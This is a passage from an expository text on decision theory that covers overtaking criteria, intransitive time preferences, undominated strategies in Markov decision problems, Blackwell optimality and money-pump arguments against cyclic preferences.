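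A fixed margin, however, can leave plans of different value unranked. With a margin of 0.1 and plans worth 1, 1.06 and 1.12, the agent ranks the third plan above the first in the long run but doesn't rank either neighbouring pair. It can avoid this by counting X as better than Y if, for some positive margin, however small, X is ahead by at least that margin at infinitely many horizons. With bounded payoffs and exponential discounting, this rule ranks plans by full discounted value.

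The two overtaking criteria that Schochetman and Smith use also ignore vanishing differences, but they can disagree when no plan has a finite total cost, as in one of their examples. The first plan costs 1 in every period. The second costs 2 in period 1, 4 in period 3, 8 in period 7, 16 in period 15 and so on, and nothing in the other periods. The second plan is never cheaper in total, but the totals are equal at horizons 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, which is enough to make it weakly overtaking optimal even though its average cost per period keeps returning to 2. Only the first plan is overtaking optimal.

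Requiring a minimum lead does not remove the undiscounted cycle of A, B and C. With any margin below 1, A still beats B, B still beats C, and C still beats A. Raising the margin to 1.5 reverses the cycle, because only leads of 2 still count, and A has these over C, C over B, and B over A. Each of these wins is one-way, whereas a rule that counts every lead cannot produce a one-way cycle. A margin of 2 eliminates all the wins, but multiplying every payoff by ten would bring them back.

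The units of the margin also matter under discounting. The leads in the rotating example shrink only because we measure them in period-1 value. Suppose the agent saves all its payoffs at an interest rate that matches δ and compares the balances at the start of the next period. The interest then cancels the discounting, and the leads are 1 or 2 at every horizon, the same as the differences in continuation value. An agent that requires a lead of more than 0.5 in these balances still has the whole cycle.

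### Cycles from comparing dates in pairs

Intransitive time preferences can also arise for reasons unrelated to horizons. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, give the example of someone who prefers 100 dollars today to 250 in two weeks, 250 in two weeks to 200 next week, and 200 next week to 100 today. This person would wait one more week for an extra 50 dollars but would not wait two weeks for an extra 150.

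In their model, prize x at date t is at least as good as prize y at date s if and only if

U(x) ≥ U(y) + φ(s, t),

where U measures how much the person values a prize and φ(s, t) is the compensation required for receiving it at t instead of s. The compensation for a long delay need not equal the sum of the compensations for its parts. If U is simply the number of dollars, the cycle arises when each one-week delay requires 40 dollars and the two-week delay requires 160. Exponential discounting is the special case in which U is the logarithm of the prize's utility and φ is proportional to the length of the delay, so the compensations for consecutive delays add up and there is no cycle.

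Every preference in this cycle is strict. Changing any of the three prizes by 5 dollars would reverse none of them, since the closest comparison has a margin of 10. The cycle also needs only three single prizes, and Ok and Masatlioglu do not extend their theory to payoff streams. Comparing running totals could never produce a cycle from three single prizes, because the totals stop changing once the last prize has arrived.

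## Which options remain choosable when the relation is not transitive

Plans A, B and C each fall behind a rival at infinitely many horizons, so an agent that accepts only plans with no such rival must reject all three. A weaker test rejects a plan only if some rival leads it at every horizon from some date on. Plans that pass this test are called undominated, and every finite menu has at least one. Menus of strategies are often infinite. In deterministic problems with finitely many states, these menus still contain an undominated strategy, but there may be none when chance is involved.

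### Choosing from a finite menu

An agent can find an undominated plan on a finite menu by starting with any plan and switching whenever another plan leads the current one eventually. Because "leads eventually" is transitive and asymmetric, the agent never returns to a plan it has left. The menu is finite, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an undominated plan.

Sen's result about acyclic preferences has nearly the same proof. If strict preferences contain no cycle, an agent that keeps switching to options it strictly prefers never returns to an earlier one, so on a finite menu it must stop at an option to which it strictly prefers nothing else. When there is a cycle, as for an agent that applies the majority rule to A, B and C, the options in it form a menu on which each option has another that the agent strictly prefers.

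If the relation is transitive and the switching starts from a rejected plan, the plan at which it ends eventually leads the rejected one. Every rejected plan therefore has a surviving plan that leads it. Acyclicity alone does not guarantee this, as the tenant with three flats shows. Her preferences are acyclic, and she rejects the far flat because she prefers the middle one. But she rejects the middle one too, and she has no preference between the far flat and the near one that she ends up with.

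A, B and C are all undominated, because each is ahead of the other two at every third horizon. Of the alternating plans, D and F are undominated, but E is not, because D is ahead of it at every horizon.

A plan can remain choosable without having the highest discounted payoff at any horizon. With δ = ½, three more constructed plans each have a total discounted value of 1: G pays 1 and then alternates between −1 and 2, H pays 0.5 in every period, and K pays 0 and then alternates between 2 and −1.

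| Horizon | G | H | K | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | G, H, K |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | K, H, G |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | G, H, K |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 1 | K, H, G |

At every horizon some plan is ahead of H, but not always the same one. H leads K at odd horizons and G at even ones, so neither is ahead of H at every horizon beyond some point. H is also never last, and an agent that does not know when the plan will stop could reasonably choose it as a compromise.

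### Consistency between menus

Sen's property α says that a plan choosable from a menu should remain choosable when some of its rivals are removed. The rule of choosing undominated plans satisfies α, because removing rivals cannot create one that eventually leads the plan. The rule also satisfies Sen's property γ, which says that a plan choosable from each of two menus is choosable from the two combined.

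Dropping rejected plans from a menu does not change the agent's choice. The surviving plans stay undominated, and a surviving plan still leads each rejected plan left on the menu. The agent can therefore work through a long list in parts, keep the undominated plans from each part, and compare only those. The tenant cannot do this safely, because only the near flat survives from all three, but the far flat becomes choosable again if she first drops the middle one.

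Sen's property β fails, however. It requires that if two options are both choosable from a menu, then either both or neither are choosable from any larger menu containing it. E and F are both choosable when they are the only options, since E leads at odd horizons and F at even ones. When D is added, F is still choosable but E is not.

No rule that gives each plan a single number and picks the highest can reproduce these choices. E and F would need the same number to be choosable together, and then D could not rule out one without ruling out the other. Full discounted value gives D, E and F the same number, so all three remain choosable under it.

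I don't think the failure of β is a defect here. Calling E and F both choosable means only that neither permanently leads the other, and D gives the agent a reason to reject E but not F. Similarly, if the person who cannot rank losing the pyramids of Giza against losing the giant panda could also choose to lose just one pyramid, losing all the pyramids would no longer be choosable, but losing the panda still might be.

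### Infinite menus and a conjecture

On an infinite menu, the switching may never stop. Suppose plan n pays 1 − 1/n in the first period and nothing afterwards, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Plan n + 1 always leads plan n, so every plan is dominated. Even a small Markov decision problem can have an infinite menu of strategies, because the agent may be free to leave a state in any period.

This particular failure cannot occur in a finite Markov decision problem with discounting, because some strategy always attains the highest full discounted value. Over every long enough horizon, that strategy has a higher discounted payoff than any given strategy with a lower full value, so only ties between optimal strategies could leave the agent without an undominated strategy. Méder, Flesch and Peeters conjectured that such ties never have this effect, but found difficulties with a proof by Zorn's lemma, as Flesch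 and colleagues report. The lemma would give an undominated strategy if every chain of better and better strategies had an upper bound, meaning a strategy at least as good as everything in the chain.

Flesch and colleagues proved the conjecture for deterministic problems by constructing, for every δ in [0, 1), a single stationary strategy that no pure strategy eventually leads, whatever the starting state. They proved the same for undiscounted running totals.

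### A path followed by a loop

The discounted construction has four steps.

1. Keep only the actions that are optimal by full discounted value.
2. List the states that the agent can reach from the start with these actions and can return to afterwards, again using only these actions.
3. Pick a state on the list with the lowest continuation value.
4. Go to that state without visiting any state twice, then repeat a loop through it forever.

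The plan with the least payoff still to come is the one ahead, so the path leads the agent to a point where it has collected a great deal, and the loop repeatedly returns it there.

No rival can stay ahead of this strategy at every horizon from some point on. A rival that is not optimal eventually falls behind. If a rival is optimal, every state it visits more than once is on the list in step 2, because it returns there using only optimal actions. Each state on that list has a continuation value at least as high as the chosen state's. Since both strategies have the same full value, the rival's running total is no higher just before any date when it is in one of these states and this strategy is in the chosen state. There are finitely many states, so the rival is in a state it visits only once on only finitely many dates. The rival is therefore not ahead at the horizons just before all but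 finitely many of this strategy's visits to the chosen state.

The construction agrees with the finite menus above. Among the alternating plans, it picks D or F, because their loops include the lowest continuation value, 0, and E's does not. A, B and C all run through the same loop, which includes 0, so the construction can pick any of them. However, it does not find every undominated strategy. It would pick G or K, which keep returning to 0, and never H, whose continuation value is always 1.

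A stationary strategy has only one action for each state, so routes from different starting states must not conflict. Flesch and colleagues build the routes one at a time, and when a new route meets an older one, it follows the older one from there. This never leads to a target with a higher continuation value, because the older route could have continued from the meeting point to the new route's target.

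### Blackwell optimal strategies

Above the Blackwell threshold, optimal strategies in a deterministic problem all pay the same in every period, so none of them leads another. Flesch and colleagues use this to show that three statements about a strategy are equivalent:

- It is Blackwell optimal.
- It is undominated at every δ above the threshold.
- It is undominated at some δ above the threshold.

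The argument that a Blackwell optimal option is undominated also holds with random transitions, because it requires only that expected payoffs agree in every period. The conjecture is therefore true in every finite problem if the agent is patient enough, though how patient the agent must be depends on the problem.

In a deterministic problem, each of the three statements also implies that the strategy is undominated without discounting. Write S_T for a stream's undiscounted running total. Its full discounted value equals

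(1 − δ)(S₁ + δS₂ + δ²S₃ + …),

which is a weighted average of all the undiscounted totals. As δ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed set of early dates goes to zero. If a rival's undiscounted lead stayed above some positive amount from some date on, the rival would have the higher discounted value for δ near 1, and the original strategy could not be Blackwell optimal.

Flesch and colleagues show that a rival path's lead cannot stay positive while shrinking towards zero. They subtract a constant from all payoffs so that the best attainable average is zero. The payoffs around every loop on the Blackwell optimal path then add up to zero. Those around the rival's loops add up to zero or a negative amount, and since a finite problem has finitely many loops, the negative amounts cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. Whenever the two paths return to the same pair of states, the rival's lead has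 therefore either stayed the same or fallen by at least a fixed amount. A positive lead can fall by that amount only finitely many times before it is gone.

The converse is false. In the earlier problem, the agent can stay for 0, or take 1 and repay it in the next period. Staying is undominated without discounting, but always taking and repaying is the only Blackwell optimal strategy.

*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* strengthens the positive result by showing that, in a deterministic problem without discounting, no pure strategy even weakly overtakes a Blackwell optimal one. This stricter test rules out staying in the example, but a plan that passes it still need not be Blackwell optimal. Suppose the alternative to staying at 0 is a plan that pays 2 and then repeats −3, 3. Its undiscounted totals are 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, so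 neither plan weakly overtakes the other. Its full discounted value is (2 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is positive at every δ, so only this plan is Blackwell optimal. Its leads are twice as large as its deficits, which matters for Blackwell optimality, but weak overtaking depends only on which plan is ahead at each horizon.

### One random transition

The conjecture fails once transitions can be random. In Flesch and colleagues' counterexample, the agent can wait and receive 0 or take a payoff of 1. If it takes the 1, it has no more choices and enters a state that pays 0, which it leaves with probability ½ at the end of each period. It then suffers a single loss and gets nothing afterwards. The loss is set so that taking the 1 is worth exactly 0 overall. At δ = ½, the loss is 6, and the expected running totals are as follows.

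| Horizon | Take in period 1 | Take in period 2 | Take in period 3 | Never take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/256 | 1/128 | 1/64 | 0 |

From horizon 4 on, taking the 1 in period 2 gives twice the total of taking it in period 1, and taking it in period 3 gives twice the total of taking it in period 2. The pattern continues for later periods, so taking the 1 in any period is worse than taking it one period later. Never taking it is worst of all. For every strategy, therefore, there is another whose total is eventually higher.

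The totals are positive because the loss may not have happened yet. Once the agent has taken the 1, the expected discounted loss that remains falls by a factor of four each period, with a factor of two from discounting and another from the chance that the loss has already happened. Waiting one more period delays this decline by a period, which multiplies the total by four, but also adds a period of discounting, which halves it, so the total doubles.

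This is also a chain for which Zorn's lemma does not help. Each strategy improves on the one before, but their limit, waiting forever, is worse than all of them. In a deterministic problem, the agent could keep its advantage by repeatedly returning to the state in which the loss is still to come. Here, the agent leaves that state by chance and cannot return.

The counterexample depends on an exact tie, as the discounted cycles do. If the loss is slightly smaller than 6, taking the 1 has a positive value, and taking it at once is the only optimal strategy. If the loss is slightly larger, never taking the 1 is the only optimal strategy. In both cases the unique optimum is undominated. Flesch and colleagues also give an undiscounted version with a loss of 1, where a smaller loss does not produce an undominated strategy. With a loss of 0.9, taking the 1 in period n gives an expected total of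 0.1 + 0.9 · (½)^(T−n−1) at every later horizon T, so waiting one more period is still always better.

The relation in the undiscounted version remains intransitive if we compare whole distributions of totals instead of expected totals. Under this rule, a strategy beats another only if, at every late horizon, its distribution stochastically dominates the other's, meaning that it gives a higher chance of exceeding any given level. The only possible totals in the undiscounted version are 0 and 1, so the strategy with the higher expected total also has the better distribution.

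Flesch and colleagues tried a second repair, in which one strategy beats another only if its realized total is certain to be ahead from some date on, though that date can depend on chance. A strategy can meet this condition using only fair bets. Suppose the agent can repeatedly gamble to win or lose 1 with equal probability. If it gambles until it is n ahead and then stops, it will reach n with probability 1, however far it falls first. Stopping at n + 1 therefore beats stopping at n, and no strategy is unbeaten. All strategies in this problem have the same expected total at every horizon, so all of them are undominated when compared by expected totals.

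Comparing long-run averages also avoids the difficulty. In their 2026 work on diffuse charges, Flesch and colleagues note that, by Neyman's results, every finite problem has a pure optimal strategy if the charge satisfies the "time value of money principle", roughly that getting the same money sooner is never worse. But in the waiting problem, expected payoffs converge to zero under every strategy, so every strategy has an average of 0 and the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

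### Randomized strategies

Allowing randomization can leave no strategy undominated, even when all transitions are certain. In another example from Flesch and colleagues, the agent can wait and receive 0 or take a payoff of 1. If it takes the 1, it repays 1 in the next period and gets nothing after that. Without discounting, every pure strategy has a total of 0 from some date on, so no pure strategy eventually leads another.

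Suppose the agent waits with probability p in each period and otherwise takes the payoff. Its expected total at horizon T is the probability of taking the 1 in exactly that period, p^(T−1)(1 − p), because the agent has already given back any earlier payoff. This is positive at every horizon, so the randomized strategy eventually has a higher expected total than any pure one. A higher p does better in the long run. At horizon 50, the expected total is about 0.0006 for p = 0.9 and about 0.006 for p = 0.99.

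Varying the probability from period to period does not help. If a strategy gives the agent some chance of taking the 1 in a given period, half of that probability could be spread across all later periods, and the new strategy would have a higher expected total at every later horizon. Any strategy with a fixed p leads the strategy of never taking the 1.

The same thing happens with discounting if the repayment is 1/δ, which makes taking the payoff worth 0. The gain comes entirely from the chance that the horizon falls between the payoff and the repayment. An agent that treats this gain as real will keep looking for strategies that spread the chance further into the future. An agent that uses only pure strategies avoids this problem, because the existence theorem for deterministic problems applies.

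### Best plans for each finite horizon

An undominated strategy need not be best at any horizon. Waiting forever is an example in the earlier problem of taking 1 once and then losing 3 in every later period. At each horizon a different strategy is ahead of it, but none stays ahead as the horizon grows.

Taking the limit of the best plans for longer and longer horizons does not always produce an undominated strategy. It does in this problem, where the plans converge to waiting forever. With A, B and C there is no limit, because the best first action keeps rotating as the horizon grows. The limit can also be a dominated strategy, even with discounting and no ties at any single horizon.

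In one example, δ = ½ and the agent chooses between two branches. The steady branch pays 0.5 in every period. The other branch pays 0 in the first period and then 1 per period for as long as the agent waits. In any period from the second on, the agent can cash out instead, which pays 2, then −2, and then 2 in every later period. Every plan has a discounted value of 1.

| Horizon | Steady branch | Wait forever | Cash out in period 3 |
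|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.9375 | 0.875 |

At every horizon T from 2 on, the best plan is to cash out in period T, which gives a total of 1. These plans converge to waiting forever as T grows. But the steady branch has a higher total than waiting forever at every horizon, and eventually has a higher total than each plan that cashes out. The steady branch is the only undominated plan, although it is best only at horizon 1.

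The general theory of such limits comes from game theory. *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine 2008, a reprint of their 1983 paper) showed that the subgame-perfect equilibria of an infinite-horizon game are limits of approximate equilibria of the game cut off at a finite date. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy at any point in the game. In an approximate one, no player can gain more than a small amount ε, and ε goes to zero as the cut-off date moves later. With a single player, the equilibria are optimal plans, so optimal plans for the infinite horizon are limits of approximately optimal plans for finite horizons.

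The theorem needs continuity at infinity, which means that what happens after a distant date can change the total only slightly. He and Sun (2020) recall that Fudenberg and Levine covered games with an infinite horizon and finitely many actions under this condition. Discounted bounded payoffs satisfy it. It fails in the undiscounted problem where the agent can take a payoff of 1 once, in any period, which is why the best finite-horizon plans for that problem can converge to never taking the payoff.

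In the example with two branches, waiting forever is within 2 · (½)^T of the best total at horizon T, and the steady branch is within (½)^T. Both gaps go to zero, so both plans count as approximate optima. The limit theorem needs the small allowance ε, but this allowance ignores the vanishing leads that determine which plan is undominated. Taking limits is a sound way to find plans with the highest full discounted value, but the agent still has to compare those plans with each other.

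### Reaching a target or staying safe

In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues ask when an undominated strategy exists if strategies are compared only by their probability of having reached a target state by each horizon.

Their first example shows how much weight the comparison gives to the distant future. One strategy succeeds with probability 0.11 at every attempt, and the other with probability ½ at the first attempt and 0.1 at every later one. Both eventually reach the target with probability 1, but the strategy with the strong start needs 6 attempts on average, against about 9 for the constant one. A patient discounter would also prefer the strong start if the agent instead received 1 in every period after reaching the target. But from the 53rd attempt on, the constant strategy is more likely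 to have reached the target, so it is the undominated one. By then, each strategy has only about a 0.2% chance of not having reached the target. This lead could be a good reason to give up the strong start only if the agent were sure of a very long horizon.

Chance again affects whether a choosable strategy exists, but "deterministic" has a different meaning here because attempts to reach the target can fail. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues call a problem deterministic if each action leads either to the target or to one particular other state. Every such problem has a pure stationary strategy that no pure strategy weakly overtakes.

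The proof uses logarithms to turn probabilities into payoffs. An action that misses the target with probability m gets a payoff of −log m. The probability of missing at every attempt so far is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and a higher running total of payoffs means a lower probability of having missed every time. The result for Blackwell optimal strategies therefore applies. In the earlier example, success probabilities of 0, ½ and ⅞ become payoffs of 0, 1 and 3 with base-2 logarithms. In each block of three attempts, the constant strategy earns 1, 1, 1 and the bunched one earns 0, 3, 0. Their running totals are 1, 2, 3 and 0, 3, 3, so each strategy again leads once before they tie.

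In the paper's second example, each of the agent's attempts normally succeeds with probability ½. Once, at a time of its choosing, the agent can raise this probability to ¾, but the next attempt is then certain to fail. The payoff is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of failure, so a normal attempt earns 1, the improved attempt earns 2 and the one after it earns 0. This is the problem of taking 1 and repaying it, with an extra 1 in every period, so every strategy, pure or randomized, again has a rival that eventually leads it. A third example builds the randomizing into the transitions, so that every pure strategy has a pure rival that eventually leads it.

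These failures rely on carefully chosen numbers. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also consider problems whose transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, so exact coincidences have probability zero. In almost all such problems, one pure stationary strategy eventually leads every other stationary strategy, from every starting state.

Under a stationary strategy, the probability of not yet having reached the target eventually shrinks by a constant factor per period. This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between states, and the strategy with the smallest factor is eventually the most likely to have reached the target. Different pure stationary strategies almost always have different factors. Randomizing between two actions in one state cannot give a smaller factor than the better of the two actions, and applying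 this to each state in turn shows that a pure strategy is best. For any stationary rival, one can compute a horizon after which the best strategy is always more likely to have reached the target.

The results carry over to safety, where the agent wants to avoid a bad state for as long as possible. The logarithmic payoffs change sign, and in the randomizing example the safe attempt must come before the risky one. For both objectives, the random-draw result covers only comparisons between stationary strategies. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open whether there is also a pure stationary strategy that is not weakly overtaken by any strategy, including those that depend on the whole history.

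## What happens to an agent that trades or plans by the relation

An agent that swaps plans whenever the new one is ahead at infinitely many horizons can start with D and end with E, although D leads E at every horizon. The swaps don't reduce its full discounted value, because D, E and F are all worth the same. Whether anyone can charge the agent for the swaps depends on whether the leads between the plans shrink, how far ahead the agent looks, and the order of the offers.

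### Two rules for accepting a swap

Suppose all swaps happen before the first payoff, so the agent exchanges whole plans. Under a loose rule, it accepts a swap if the new plan leads the current one at infinitely many horizons. Under a cautious rule, it accepts only if the new plan leads at every horizon from some point on.

Under the loose rule, an agent that holds D accepts F, which is ahead of D at even horizons. It then accepts E, which is ahead of F at odd horizons. Its running total at horizon T is now 1/2^T lower than D's, because E gives 0.5 less than D in the first period and 0.5 more in every later period. At δ = ½ the later gains have a discounted value of exactly 0.5, which offsets the first-period loss, but at any finite horizon some of those gains are still to come.

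The agent can trade in a cycle with only two plans, D and F. Each is ahead of the other at infinitely many horizons, so the agent will swap one for the other and back again as often as someone offers.

With the cautious rule, the agent follows the switching procedure of the previous section. It never gives up D, switches to D if it starts with E, and keeps F if it starts with F. Because "leads eventually" is transitive, no finite series of swaps can leave the agent with a plan that eventually trails one it held earlier.

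An agent can also trade by the majority rule, switching to a plan only if it is ahead of the current one at more than half of all horizons. This agent keeps D when offered F, because F is ahead at exactly half. In the rotating example, however, it switches from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A.

### The money-pump argument

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with the first published example of such a circle, from 1955. A dean can offer a candidate a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (A), an associate professorship at 5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at 6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. The dean takes a bribe of 20 dollars for each change of contract. After moving from A to C to B and back to A, the candidate has the original contract and 60 dollars less.

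A money-pump argument says that such preferences are irrational because they can make an otherwise rational agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance. Gustafsson's version against cyclic preferences rests on these assumptions:

- A strict preference survives some small payment. If the agent prefers X to Y, there is a slightly worse version of X, which Gustafsson calls a souring, that it still prefers to Y.
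- What it is rational to choose at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.
- The agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept by refusing every offer.
- If preferences force an agent to do something irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational everywhere, however unlikely that situation is.

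Discounted cycles need an exact tie in value, so the last assumption matters for them. If that assumption is correct, the rarity of such ties is not a reason to dismiss the cycles.

The argument also concerns strict preferences, and the rotating plans form a cycle of strict preferences only under the majority rule. Under the loose rule, the plans beat each other, so the agent strictly prefers neither, but it still trades as if each win were a reason to switch. A money pump then counts against the trading rule, but not necessarily against any ranking of the plans.

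### Fixed fees

With discounting, the first assumption fails for money because a fee, like a small bonus, breaks the tie in full value. If δ = ½ and someone charges 0.01 to swap A for C, A's discounted total is higher than C's total minus the fee at every horizon from 7 on, so the agent refuses the swap under all three rules.

In the same design with a general δ, C leads A by δ^T at the horizons T where it leads, and a fee of c is larger than that lead when T > ln c / ln δ. The first such horizons are listed below, with fees measured in period-1 value.

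| Discount factor | Fee of 0.3 | Fee of 0.01 | Fee of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 44 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 120 | 459 | 1,375 |

All these rules ignore any finite stretch of horizons, so a patient agent can refuse to trade A for C even when it sees that C, minus a tiny fee, is ahead of A at most of the first thousand horizons.

Postponing the fee does not help the exploiter. At δ = ½, a fee of 0.3 due in period 30 is worth less than a billionth of a unit in period 1, but it outweighs C's lead at every horizon from 31 on. Measuring the leads in an interest-bearing account, where they never shrink, does not help either, because the unpaid interest on the fee grows without limit.

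In the undiscounted example with steady margins, an exploiter can charge the agent a fee for each trade around the cycle. C leads A by 1 at two of every three horizons, so after a fee of 0.3 it still leads by 0.7 at those horizons. The same is true of B over C and A over B. After three trades, the agent is back at A with 0.9 less at every horizon, and the exploiter can start again.

An agent with the loose rule is easier to exploit. B leads A by 2 at every third horizon, and C leads B and A leads C by the same amount equally often. The exploiter can offer the swaps in that order, charge 1.9 for each, and collect 5.7 per round. An agent with the majority rule refuses these swaps, because the new plan is ahead at only a third of the horizons.

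### Loans in place of fees

A fixed fee doesn't work under discounting because it lowers the plan's full value. An exploiter can instead ask for a fair loan, which lowers every running total but leaves the full value unchanged.

Suppose δ = ½ and each swap requires the agent to lend 0.1 in the first period and receive 0.1 in every later period. The loan lowers the running total at horizon T by 0.2/2^T. C led A by 1/2^T, so C with the loan still leads by 0.8/2^T at the same horizons. The agent therefore swaps A for C with the loan. For the same reason, it then swaps C for B with a second loan, and B for A with a third. It ends up with the following totals.

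| Horizon | A at the start | A after three swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9625 |

The first assumption of the money-pump argument therefore holds if a fair loan counts as a souring. It must count as one for an agent that ranks plans by their running totals, because the original plan A has a higher running total than the plan with the loans at every horizon. With enough rounds, the exploiter can make the sum the agent hands over in the first period as large as they like.

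If only full discounted value matters, the agent has lost nothing. The exploiter gains only if it is more impatient than the agent or expects the arrangement to end before it finishes repaying. The loan pump is a problem for an agent that cares about vanishing leads, but is weaker evidence of irrationality than a pump that takes money permanently.

### Two-step trees

So far the agent has judged each swap as if it were the last. An agent with foresight can use backward induction. It works out what it would choose at the last node, then treats that choice as settled when it decides at the node before.

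The order of the offers then matters. In the first and third rows of this table, the second offer comes only if the agent accepts the first, while in the second row it comes only if the agent refuses the first. The agent uses the loose rule throughout.

| Plan held | First offer | Second offer | Result without foresight | Result with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | F | E | E | D |
| D | E | F | F | E |
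| A | B | C | C | C |

In the first tree, the agent knows that it would exchange F for E, so its first choice is between D and E. D leads E at every horizon, so the agent keeps D.

Foresight does not protect an agent with the rotating plans in this way. The agent predicts that it would later trade B for C, but C also leads A infinitely often, so it still trades A for B. In the steady-margin example, it would even give up 0.3 for each swap, because C minus the total of 0.6 still leads A by 0.4 at two of every three horizons.

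Foresight can also do harm, as in the second tree. An agent without foresight refuses E, accepts F and ends with an undominated plan. An agent that foresees that refusing E would lead it to accept F compares the two, finds that E is ahead at odd horizons, and takes E, although it could have kept D by refusing both offers. It makes this mistake because it follows the loose rule. A cautious agent would have refused F, so it would have had no reason to accept E.

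### Pumps that work on an agent with foresight

Backward induction stops the usual three-step pump. Suppose an agent using the majority rule holds A in the steady-margin example and knows it will be offered C, then B, then A less 0.3. If it held B, it would accept the last offer, so taking B would leave it with A less 0.3. It prefers C to that, so it would keep C when offered B. Its first choice is therefore between A and C, and it takes C and pays nothing.

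The pump in Rabinowicz's *Money pump with foresight* (2000) overcomes this defence because the exploiter is persistent. Gustafsson describes a pump of this kind, in which the exploiter makes three offers in all and repeats any that the agent rejects. The agent starts with A. The exploiter offers it C while it holds A, B while it holds C, and A less 0.3 while it holds B.

At the third offer, the agent accepts whatever trade it is offered. If it accepts C at the first offer, it can then accept B and end with A less 0.3, or refuse B, get the same offer again and end with B. It prefers A less 0.3. If it refuses C at the first offer, it can accept C at the second and end with B, or refuse again and end with C. It prefers B. The first choice is therefore between A less 0.3 and B, so the agent accepts C and ends with the plan it had at the start, less 0.3.

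This reasoning requires the agent to trust its own later choices, even at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Someone who has just made a mistake may reasonably expect to make another, and Gustafsson shows that such expectations can stop the money pump. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) gives another decision problem in which foresight leads to a self-defeating choice, and this one does not need the contested assumption about trust.

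Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid it too, with a pump in which every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. An agent that holds A gets up to three offers:

1. It can pay 0.3 to keep A and receive no further offers.
2. If it refuses, it can take B and receive no further offers.
3. If it refuses again, it can exchange A for C.

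With the steady margins and the majority rule, the agent would take C at the third offer. It prefers B to C, so it would take B at the second. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between A minus 0.3 and B, and it pays. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept A without paying.

The agent pays more if it gets more offers at the beginning. If it foresees ending with A less 0.3, it would rather take C less 0.6 at once. It would prefer B less 0.9 to that, and A less 1.2 to B less 0.9. Three extra offers therefore add 0.9 to what it pays, and enough of them can ruin it. With discounting, fixed fees again fail, but fair loans work in the same tree.

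An agent that follows the cautious rule is safe from all these pumps, because it refuses every offer. But "leads eventually" leaves many pairs unranked, and Gustafsson has a separate argument against preferences with such gaps. Suppose an agent might choose either of two unranked plans, but avoids any branch that might turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better. In the steady-margin example, this agent holds A and gets four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series.

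| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A less 0.1 | offer 2 |
| 2 | A less 0.2 | offer 3 |
| 3 | B | offer 4 |
| 4 | B less 0.1 | keeps A |

The relation doesn't rank the two possible outcomes at the fourth offer, so the agent might end up with either. It would therefore take B at the third offer to avoid the risk of getting B less 0.1. At the second offer, it might take A less 0.2 or go on to B, because the relation doesn't rank these either. To avoid the risk of getting A less 0.2, the agent takes A less 0.1 at the first offer, and so gives up 0.1 for a plan it already had.

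A cautious agent that always keeps its current plan when the alternative is unranked would refuse all four offers. Gustafsson argues that an agent must take precautions even when it is certain what it will do later, because whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on which choices actually follow. This is hard to accept, since an agent that is certain to keep A has no risk to guard against.

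### Consistency over time

When an agent makes a plan and later acts against it, the usual suspicion is that its preferences have changed. Exponential discounting rules this out. If X and Y pay the same in periods 1 to s, then at any later horizon T

V_T(X) − V_T(Y) = δ^s · [total of X from s+1 to T − total of Y from s+1 to T],

where the totals in brackets are discounted to period s+1. The shared past cancels, and δ^s is positive. The plan that is ahead at T as seen from period 1 is therefore also ahead at T as seen from period s+1. This holds at every horizon, so none of the relations between the two plans changes with time. If the choice between A, B and C comes four periods later, for example, every lead is 1/16 as large in period-1 value, but the same rotation follows.

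Hyperbolic discounting can produce such a change of mind. Suppose an agent prefers a payoff of 15 in 31 days to a payoff of 10 in 30 days, but prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow. If it always counts delays from the current date, it will switch to the 10 after thirty days.

When two plans have different past payoffs, those payoffs do not cancel in a comparison of the plans. By period 2 in the discounted rotating example, an agent with A has collected 1 and has payoffs worth 0 still to come, while an agent with C has collected nothing and has payoffs worth 2 to come. If the agent with A can switch to C's remaining payoffs, it should, because its plan would then have a full value of 2. This isn't a change of mind either, because the original menu had no plan that combined A's early payoffs with C's later ones.

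The agent's preferences stay the same over time, which also weakens one defence of cyclic preferences. Brian Hedden compares the agent at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose rationally and together reach an outcome that is worse for both. Gustafsson points out that those players have conflicting preferences, whereas an agent in a money pump has the same preferences at every node and knows what it chose before, so one would expect it to be able to coordinate with itself.

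### Endless improvements with a bad limit

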